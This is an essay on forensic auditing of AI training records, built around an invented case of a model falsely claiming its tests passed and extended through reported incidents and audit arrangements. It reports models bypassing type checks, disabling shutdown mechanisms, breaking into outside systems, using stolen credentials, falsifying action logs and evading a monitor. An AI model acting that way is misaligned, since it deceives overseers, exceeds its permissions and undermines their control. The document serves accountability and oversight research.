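A model's lineage covers the models it came from and the data, settings and other models that shaped it at each stage. This lineage can be hard to reconstruct even when the developer publishes nearly everything. For example, information about the models and datasets behind Olmo 3 is scattered across its technical report, model cards and code repositories, and each of those models and datasets has its own lineage.

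An auditor could independently check whether the released model descends from the checkpoints the developer handed over. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes how Kuditipudi and colleagues also used traces of training order to test whether one model derives from another. They correlated the first model's data order with the probabilities the second model assigned to the same texts. The test needs only part of the order and works even after someone has fine-tuned the second model.

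In the invented case, the lineage consists of a base model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The auditor runs the saved checkpoints on the 1,000 tasks and finds that the rate of false claims rises from 2% at checkpoint A to 14% at checkpoint B. Between A and B, the model trained on twelve task sets of equal size. At A, the developer had also shortened the time limit for each attempt.

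### Testing rival explanations

The auditor lists the explanations before testing any of them, and includes the possibility that nothing happened except a counting error.

| Explanation | Prediction | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The count is wrong | Many counted cases include a test run after all | 98 of 100 cases checked by hand are genuine |
| Fine-tuning examples taught the habit | The examples contain false claims, and the rate is already high at A | A few examples do, but the rate at A is only 2% |
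| A task set rewards the claim | False claims score higher than honest reports on the same task | True of one set, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.45 |
| The shorter time limit discourages testing | The rate rises whichever task set is missing | Needs retraining |
| The model misreads command logs | It makes the same mistake about another model's log | It correctly says that no test ran in 96% of such logs |

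In the suspect set, a second model scores the final message without seeing the command log, so it can't tell a true claim from a false one. The few bad fine-tuning examples might explain the 2% at A, but not the later rise.

Next, the auditor compares activations on true and false claims and finds a direction that separates them. Adding this direction to checkpoint A's activations raises its rate of false claims to 9%. The direction is also active when checkpoint B generates claims to have read documentation it never opened, a fault nobody had reported. The auditor can now test for this fault too, but the direction doesn't identify the cause.

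The auditor also has to examine the environment in which the model attempted the tasks. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues on models that exploit loopholes in their training environment, such as hidden correlations, even when the reward function is correct. In the invented case, the program that runs the tests failed to start in a third of attempts at the suspect set.

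### Telling a bad disposition from confusion

A model that falsely reports passing tests may be confused about what it did, or it may be cutting corners. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls investigating such questions model forensics. It classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model deliberately evading oversight could get around a simple safeguard that would stop a confused one.

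The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which investigators found more benign explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism even when instructed not to. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

The accompanying paper, *Model Incrimination*, sets out a two-step method. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then change the prompt or the environment to test what each hypothesis predicts. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so the paper relies on independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

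One of its case studies resembles the invented one. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to add an automatic check for type errors to a code library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many such errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of attempts, the model got around the check without fixing them all. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, workarounds became steadily rarer, as we would expect if the model was avoiding effort. When asked about the same situation in the third person, the model never said to leave the errors alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

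The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The model did not choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. This conclusion is cautious because the model might have recognised the test, been confused by it, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

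Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. In an earlier set of case studies, Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2.5 improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model added warnings for investors in 65% of attempts. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, and removing several other concerns as well cut it to about 3%. Changing the client's country had an effect only after some of the other concerns had been removed. The ethical material had the largest effect of any single factor, but it was not the reason the model gave most often.

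A model's stated reasons have already misled an investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic later said it should not have made such a strong claim about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

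In the invented case, the auditor runs the same kind of experiment. Making the tests finish in one second instead of ten minutes lowers the rate of false claims from 14% to 6%, which suggests that the model is partly avoiding slow work. Requiring the model to list its commands before the final message lowers the rate to 5%. The list might remind a careless model to check, but it might also deter a model that misleads users only when it doesn't have to account for itself, so the auditor leaves the motive unresolved.

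### Retraining without the suspect set

The developer then restarts training from checkpoint A three times, keeping the shorter time limit:

| Training from checkpoint A | False claims |
|---|---|
| All twelve task sets | 14% |
| Without the suspect set | 3% |
| Without another set of the same size | 13% |

The run with all twelve sets shows that restarting from A reproduces the fault. Removing the suspect set eliminates 11 percentage points of the 12-point increase, while removing the other set eliminates only one. With 1,000 tasks per run, chance could shift the higher rates by about two points and the lower ones by about one, so the gap between 3% and 13% is much too large to be due to chance.

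That calculation doesn't account for differences between training runs, which also affected Xiao and Aranguri's random removals in OLMo 2. Repeating each run with other random seeds would strengthen the result. The auditor also checks that the model trained without the suspect set still solves about as many coding tasks, in case it has simply learned less.

The experiment shows that, with this training recipe, something in the suspect set caused most of the rise. The shorter time limit can't explain the rise by itself, because the run that gave 3% also used it. But removing the set removed both the broken test program and the faulty scorer. The model may have learned to skip testing because the tests so often failed to start, and it might have made false claims even under a better scorer. To find out, the developer would have to keep the set and the broken program but use a scorer that checks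 the command log. If the rate stayed near 3%, the faulty scorer would be the cause, and if it rose to 14% again, the broken program would be the more likely cause.

An investigation may end without finding a cause. Anthropic searched its models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning it saw in Mythos 5. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent over training, and Anthropic did not identify a definitive root cause. More alignment training reduced the tendency but did not show where it came from.

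### Reporting the result

The auditor should give each finding a separate confidence level. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade findings mainly by how much access the investigator had, but the tests the auditor ran seem a better basis. An auditor with full access who has only computed attribution scores has weaker evidence about a cause than one who has also retrained the model.

In the invented case, the auditor has high confidence that the rate rose from 2% to 14% and that the suspect set caused most of the rise, but only medium confidence that the scorer was responsible and not the broken test program. The auditor doesn't say in the report whether the model knows its claims are false. The auditor describes the activation evidence as supporting material, which is probably wise. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from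 a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and similar behaviour need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulation decisions on them.

With fewer records, the auditor would have to report less:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | Confidence in the cause |
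|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and training data | The suspect set caused most of the rise | High |
| Training data, but no checkpoints | The suspect set rewards false claims and is a likely cause | Medium |
| Neither | The released model makes false claims in 14% of tasks | None |

Without checkpoints, the auditor can't measure when the rate rose or restart training from just before the rise. The habit might even date from pretraining. Old test results, user complaints and version histories may still give an approximate date. Staeves and colleagues consider established forensic techniques adequate for finding when abnormal behaviour first occurred. The auditor can also still compare scores if "training data" includes the rollouts and the scoring program.

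If the auditor also lacks the training data, they can study when the model makes false claims but not what in its training caused it to make them. They could train another model with a similar faulty scorer to show that such a scorer can produce the habit, but this wouldn't show that it did so in the audited model.

### Searching for faults nobody has seen

The invented audit began with a complaint, so the auditor knew what to count. An auditor looking for unknown faults has to begin with situations where something might go wrong. In one such search, Anthropic researchers devised settings where an agent's failure could do harm, wrote them as simulated deployments, and used Petri to run models through them. An auditor who finds a fault this way can then investigate its cause.

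A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a fault occurs with probability $p$ in each independent attempt. The chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 attempts with no detected failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. If the detector catches only half of the failures, the rate could be as high as 0.6%. A fault that occurs once in a million attempts has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts.

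Goodfire describes a way to make rare faults easier to find when an earlier version of the model is available. At each token, it exaggerates the difference between the two versions' logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger exaggeration. Goodfire says this can reveal a one-in-a-million behaviour with far fewer samples. An auditor would still have to confirm the fault in the unamplified model, because that is the one people use and its failure rate is different.

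More samples don't help if they come from the wrong situations. Before the break-ins, Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some of the transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as severe. An auditor who finds no problems should therefore report which situations the audit covered, how it covered them, and how many samples it used.

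### Records to keep during training

An audit like the invented one is possible only if the developer has kept the right records:

- **Data:** every version of each dataset, its sources and any changes to it, the order in which the model saw the examples, and the models and prompts that generated any synthetic text.
- **Training set-up:** code, settings, random seeds, software versions and hardware.
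- **Checkpoints:** weights and optimizer state at regular intervals, and before every change to the data, rewards or environment.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the tasks and environments, complete rollouts with reasoning and tool outputs, every score and advantage estimate, and the version of the scorer that produced it.
- **Tests:** results from a fixed set of prompts on each checkpoint, with the individual answers as well as the averages.
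- **Decisions:** who changed the training data, rewards or settings, when and why, along with any early reports of odd behaviour.
- **Release:** which checkpoint, instructions and settings users received at any given time.
- **Custody:** logs of access, copying and deletion.

For agents that work with files, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, so that investigators can recreate an incident. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, whose responses can change, so the developer should save those responses too.

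The developer should hash, sign and deposit all these records as it creates them, just as it would a dataset's fingerprint. Hashes made after a complaint can't show whether anyone altered the records before they were hashed.

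## What stands in the way?

No outsider appears to have had a full set of these records for a frontier model. A developer could choose to remove some obstacles, for example by keeping rollouts longer or giving up control over what auditors publish. Others would remain even if the developer cooperated fully. Retraining a large model costs too much to do often, two runs of the same training rarely match exactly, and nobody yet has a practical way to rule out deception by the developer.

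### Why developers restrict access

Developers have some good reasons for caution. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access lets outsiders infer some of a model's characteristics, extract training text, or train a copy on its outputs. A training audit requires access to more valuable material, including the mix of data, the scoring programs, and the record of which experiments failed. An engineer could remember much of this without copying any files. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Training data may also contain personal information, and each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

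Lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about their data. The New York Times and the publisher of Mother Jones have both sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies their claims. A list of training documents sorted by source would be very useful to such plaintiffs, and a report on a model's faults could help others. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against commissioning an audit.

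These are better reasons for controlling access than for refusing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should stay confidential, but points out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. AI developers have also begun to share more. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text.

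### Bringing the auditor to the data

The simplest remedy is for auditors to work at the developer's offices. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's agents. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises, and could read internal code and documentation. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

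The trial seems to have worked as a way to find faults while protecting secrets, but it did less to inform the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

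Another option is to send the auditor's code to the data. The developer's machines might run it to count the documents that contain a suspected trigger, or to compute an attribution score for every example, and release only the results. A secure enclave makes those results more trustworthy. It is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and it can sign a hash of the program it ran, so the auditor can check that the developer didn't run a different program.

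Using the enclave doesn't prove that the developer gave the program the right data, so the auditor still needs a fingerprint of the dataset taken before training. The results can also leak secrets, because an auditor who can check whether any given sentence is in the corpus could slowly reconstruct parts of it. The developer would therefore want to limit the queries. No developer appears to have published a trial of this arrangement on a frontier model's training data.

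### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of outsiders investigating a developer's records. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood study the agents' logs at its offices. They initially had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, which brought the total to six days.

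| Subject | What the researchers could examine |
|---|---|
| Agents' messages | A copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text |
| OpenAI's staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| OpenAI's own systems | No direct access, but they could request more data |
| The internal model behind about 95% of the agents | No queries, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
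| Events before 26 June or after 13 July | Out of scope |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Out of scope |

The last exclusion matters most for a forensic audit. METR had previously listed how the behaviour arose in training among the questions such an investigation could address. One researcher mentioned OpenAI's training of agents to collaborate, which OpenAI's own report treats as a possible cause, but this was outside the scope of the team's investigation. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used the internal model.

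The agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the terms were better than those for METR (2025), a review of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, which METR had to submit to OpenAI for approval.

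An auditor that depends on being invited back has a conflict of interest even if it takes no fee. METR took no payment for the 2026 investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions during a busy period.

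Some of the criticism came from people close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said it covered only a small part of the events and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the severity of the incident. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports his remarks. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, AI companies can provide access too. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to support future investigations.

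The extra visits improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete their collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A training auditor could use the same method, for instance by picking random entries from the reward log and asking for the matching rollouts.

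### Using AI models to read the logs

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens (roughly 2.25 million words), and nearly a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose output ran to well over a thousand pages.

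These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. The researchers had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

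GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had something like a conflict of interest, because it was one of the models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they couldn't rule them out.

An auditor could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer. Confidentiality rules might forbid sending logs to a rival, but an open-weight model could run on the audited company's own machines. The auditor should also mix in transcripts with known misconduct. If the model catches 40 of 50, the auditor can report a miss rate of about 20% for misconduct of that kind. Real misconduct may be harder to spot, but a rough error rate would still be more useful than a general warning that AI models make mistakes.

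### What outside assessors can now see

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations for the first round: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work is the closest to a training audit. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control.

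*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training. The Hugging Face investigators lacked this evidence, but how much of it Apollo gets will depend largely on who decides what is relevant.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its publications, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

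Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

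Critics agree with Transluce on that point. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. This would hamper a training audit, because the reasons for changing a reward or dropping a dataset may be recorded only in those messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor.

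*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms, which would also stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry, and be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. None of these measures requires a technical advance. For training audits, the most useful change would be to let auditors extend the scope when the evidence points outside it, as the remark about collaboration training did at OpenAI.

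### Storage, computing and retraining

Attribution methods that compare gradients can produce a lot of data. One gradient for a model with 10 billion weights takes 20 GB at 2 bytes per number, so gradients for a million training examples take 20 petabytes. Using a random projection to shorten each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to about 8 GB.

Shortening the gradients loses some accuracy. For two unrelated gradients, the cosine, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, should be 0. After projection to $k$ numbers, it has a typical error of

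$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.016$$

Suppose one example has a weak but real cosine of 0.03 with the behaviour under investigation, and the other million are unrelated to it. About 27,000 of the unrelated examples would score above 0.03 by chance, so the auditor would probably never look at the related one. Keeping 65,536 numbers per gradient would reduce the error to about 0.004 and practically eliminate such false matches in this idealised case. This would still need only about 131 GB of storage. But the projection discards the information about which weights or layers each example affected, and the auditor can't recover it without computing the gradients again.

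Computing time is a bigger problem than storage. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring a million examples would take almost two weeks with influence functions and 16 hours with the vector filter. An auditor could run the filter on everything and then run influence functions on only the top 10,000. This would take about 19 hours altogether, but the filter may discard the real cause before influence functions can score it.

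An auditor who wanted a gradient for every pretraining document would need about as much computing power as the original pretraining, because calculating a gradient takes about six operations per weight per token, the same as training on the text.

The same rule gives a rough price for retraining. Suppose the 10-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens, on chips that achieve 400 trillion operations per second and cost $2 an hour to rent:

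1. Training takes $6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.
2. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this is 1.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 417,000 chip-hours.
3. The chips cost about $830,000.

Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text would cost a hundred times as much, or $83 million. Repeating the run 12 times to measure chance variation, as Paulo and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments, would cost about $1 billion. A developer would also have to divert chips from training its next model. Full retraining is therefore practical for small models and short fine-tuning runs, but seldom for a frontier model.

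If the behaviour arose late, the auditor may only need to repeat the last 2% of the $83 million run from a checkpoint, which costs about $1.7 million per attempt. If the cause lies early in pretraining, the auditor can experiment on smaller models instead, but the results, like influence rankings, may not carry over to the full-size model.

### Evidence that no longer exists

Storing records costs little by comparison. In a common set-up, a checkpoint with its optimizer state takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a thousand checkpoints of the 10-billion-weight model would take 140 TB. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $2,800 a month. Ten million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each would take less than a terabyte as plain text. Storage costs are therefore a weak reason for deleting records, though a developer may have other reasons, such as privacy rules or fear of theft.

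The logs from the Hugging Face incident were incomplete, even though OpenAI had kept a great deal. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing, and resets of the agents' working environments had erased parts of many transcripts. The agents had also falsified some transcripts by making them show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, but more sophisticated falsifications would have been harder to detect.

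Hashing the logs would not have helped, because these entries were false from the moment the system recorded them. In October 2026, METR called on developers to treat the tools that record models' actions as security-critical infrastructure. One way to protect these tools is to record commands on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. The same precaution would protect reward logs during training.

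Other companies hold some of the evidence an audit needs. If a company fine-tunes its model on the outputs of another company's model, the second company has the records of how that teacher model acquired its behaviors, but it may have retired the teacher or be unwilling to help. Buyers of synthetic data could require the supplier to keep the model, prompts and settings for as long as the student model is in use. Contracts can't do this for model-written text on the open web, because nobody reliably knows which model wrote which text.

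Even complete records may not let an auditor reproduce a training run exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. These tiny differences build up over thousands of updates. In reinforcement learning, a single different token can change the rest of a rollout.

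Developers can fix the order of the calculations, which usually slows training, but an exact rerun would still need the same software and similar hardware. It is more practical to repeat the training several times with and without the suspected data and compare the average misbehaviour rates. If the rates from identical runs typically differ from their average by 2 percentage points, an auditor with one run on each side would need a gap of about 5.5 points to be reasonably sure of a real effect. With eight runs on each side, a gap of 2 points would be enough. Repeating a short fine-tuning run this many times is affordable, but repeating anything longer is very expensive.

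### What a dishonest developer could do

A developer can mislead an auditor without forging anything. It can agree to a narrow scope for the audit, supply an unrepresentative sample of rollouts, or let an automatic deletion rule erase relevant records. With more effort, it could leave a dataset off its list of training data, hand over checkpoints from a cleaner training run, or replace a faulty scoring program with a corrected one.

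Cryptographic commitments during training would make several of these tricks much harder. After training, the best approach is to compare records that different people made for different purposes. Invoices show which data the company bought, the code history shows when someone changed a scoring program, and usage logs show how many chip-hours each run took. If the declared training needs 417,000 chip-hours and the logs show 800,000, the auditor should ask what the other 383,000 were for. This comparison could expose a hidden training run, but it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

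*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels that show how much an audit relies on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the first level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions only at the fourth level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. For now, auditors can at least separate what they checked from what the company told them. METR's Hugging Face report does this well by repeatedly attributing unverified claims to OpenAI.

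### Who could do the work

A training audit needs people who have run large training jobs, can read reward code, and know the statistics of attribution and retraining. It also needs someone experienced in handling evidence. Few organisations outside the developers have all these skills, and the same organisations appear repeatedly in the recent cases. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident and tested OpenAI's monitoring, and METR is also one of the four new assessors.

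Auditors with the right expertise often have ties to the company they would audit. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. This should help Apollo understand OpenAI's training, but it could end up judging methods it helped refine. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which sounds more like consulting than auditing. Waiting periods would protect independence but keep former developer staff from auditing while their knowledge is most current.

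*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations with different skills form consortia, and that the field create an accreditation scheme with specialist qualifications. It also calls for a body that can withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. Open models would be good for training auditors, because people can practise on complete records without anyone's permission. Finding faults planted in such models could also serve as an accreditation exam.

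## Which existing audits would it extend?

Some existing checks on AI developers already involve evidence that a forensic audit needs. For example, security auditors look for digital signatures on checkpoints, and European officials can demand a description of the training data. Extending these checks would probably be easier than starting a new kind of audit, because they already have staff, contracts and in some cases legal force. However, few of them currently try to trace a model's behaviour to its cause.

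### Capability evaluations and red teaming

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. In red teaming, testers look for inputs that get past the model's safeguards. Outside organisations do both, often by arrangement with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations METR has carried out in partnership with developers, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. For GPT-5, outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But assessors seldom get more than a few weeks to test a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they often have only days.

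Training records would make test results easier to interpret. A high score means less if the test's questions and answers were in the training data, which an auditor can check by searching the corpus. Records would also help explain refusals. One model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developer filtered the chemistry out of the training text, and another because later training taught it to refuse. Both would pass the same test, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the second kind of protection, as Casper and colleagues point out. An auditor with the data could tell the two models apart, but so could an auditor with permission to fine-tune them, probably at lower cost.

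Records would also help after a red team finds a weakness. Developers can train the model on the attacks that worked, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may not fix the underlying problem. If an auditor traces the weakness to a group of training examples, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's preference pairs, the developer can correct those examples and look for other faults they may have caused.

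### Developers' own alignment audits

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Some recent cards describe alignment audits, in which the developer's staff look for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. These audits come closest to a forensic audit, because the staff have access to everything. In one small forensic finding, Anthropic discovered that half-translated training examples had made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. However, the developer decides which oddities to trace, holds all the evidence and writes the report.

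*Frontier AI Auditing* compares a system card to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an independent auditor checks. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the paper counts that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. METR has since reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

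A reviewer could extend this practice by picking one causal claim from a system card and asking for the evidence behind it. For the language fault, that evidence would be the faulty examples, the fault's rate at each checkpoint and, if possible, the results of a short training run without those examples. Checking one claim would take far less work than a full audit, and developers might make causal claims more carefully if they knew someone might check them.

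### Model cards and data summaries

A model card is a short description of a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. A published data summary describes the training data equally broadly. An auditor can test the claims in both. If a summary states that a fifth of the text came from licensed books, the auditor can compare that figure with the corpus and the invoices for those books.

Even an accurate summary leaves out most of what matters for tracing a behaviour. It might describe a billion web pages in one line, which would be the same whether or not they included 250 poisoned documents. It also covers data but not rewards, so an accurate summary of GPT-5.4's training data could have omitted the reward that favoured goblins. Casper and colleagues cite studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets after others had overlooked it. The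 researchers found it by examining the data itself, which people cannot do with only a summary.

### Management and security audits

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and recording where its data came from. It doesn't show that a particular record is correct or that a model is safe.

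The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) deals more directly with the training process. It tells auditors to review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers, and to confirm that earlier independent audits covered the training environment and data pipelines. It also tells them to check that the company signs its weights and checkpoints, tracks versions, and can link each model to the code that produced it.

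It instructs the auditor to obtain a complete list of the models developed during the period and compare it with the logs of training jobs, which would be especially useful in a forensic audit. If the list has 57 models and the logs show 60 jobs, the three extra jobs may have crashed in the first hour, or one of them may have produced a model the company didn't mention. Security auditors who already make this comparison could also check whether the rollouts and scoring programs from each job still exist.

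The guidelines also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a component, users can check which of their programs contain it. A similar list for a model would include its datasets, base model, teacher models and scoring programs. If one of the datasets turned out to be poisoned, the developer would know which models to examine. Fixing those models would usually be harder than replacing a faulty software component, because deleting a dataset doesn't remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

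### Auditing the whole supply chain

Harm from an AI system may have nothing to do with how its model was trained. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argue that audits concentrate too much on the model and the finished product, and overlook how the parts in between affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. An audit of the language model's training would find nothing wrong, because the model responded suitably to the classification it received.

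A forensic auditor should first try to reproduce the behaviour with the model alone, without the surrounding instructions, filters and databases. Failing to reproduce it doesn't rule out the model as a cause. Neumann and Singh stress that some effects appear only when components interact, and that each company in the chain sees only the parts it manages. An open-weight model only partly solves this visibility problem, because the software around it may still be closed.

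Most of their examples come from the part of the supply chain between the model and the user. A training audit would follow the chain in the other direction, to the companies that sold the data, labelled it or supplied the model that generated it. Audits in either direction require evidence from firms that have no contract with the auditor, which is a good reason to write audit rights into supply contracts.

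### Accident investigation

Aviation has had much longer to develop this kind of inquiry. International rules require an investigation after a serious accident, with the purpose of preventing another one, not assigning blame. Airliners must carry flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to produce evidence. The manufacturer takes part because it knows the aircraft best, but the Board writes the conclusions.

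AI has no equivalent of this body. METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited them, and the invitation did not cover training. Training records would be the closest thing to a flight recorder, with the advantage of covering the period when the fault developed.

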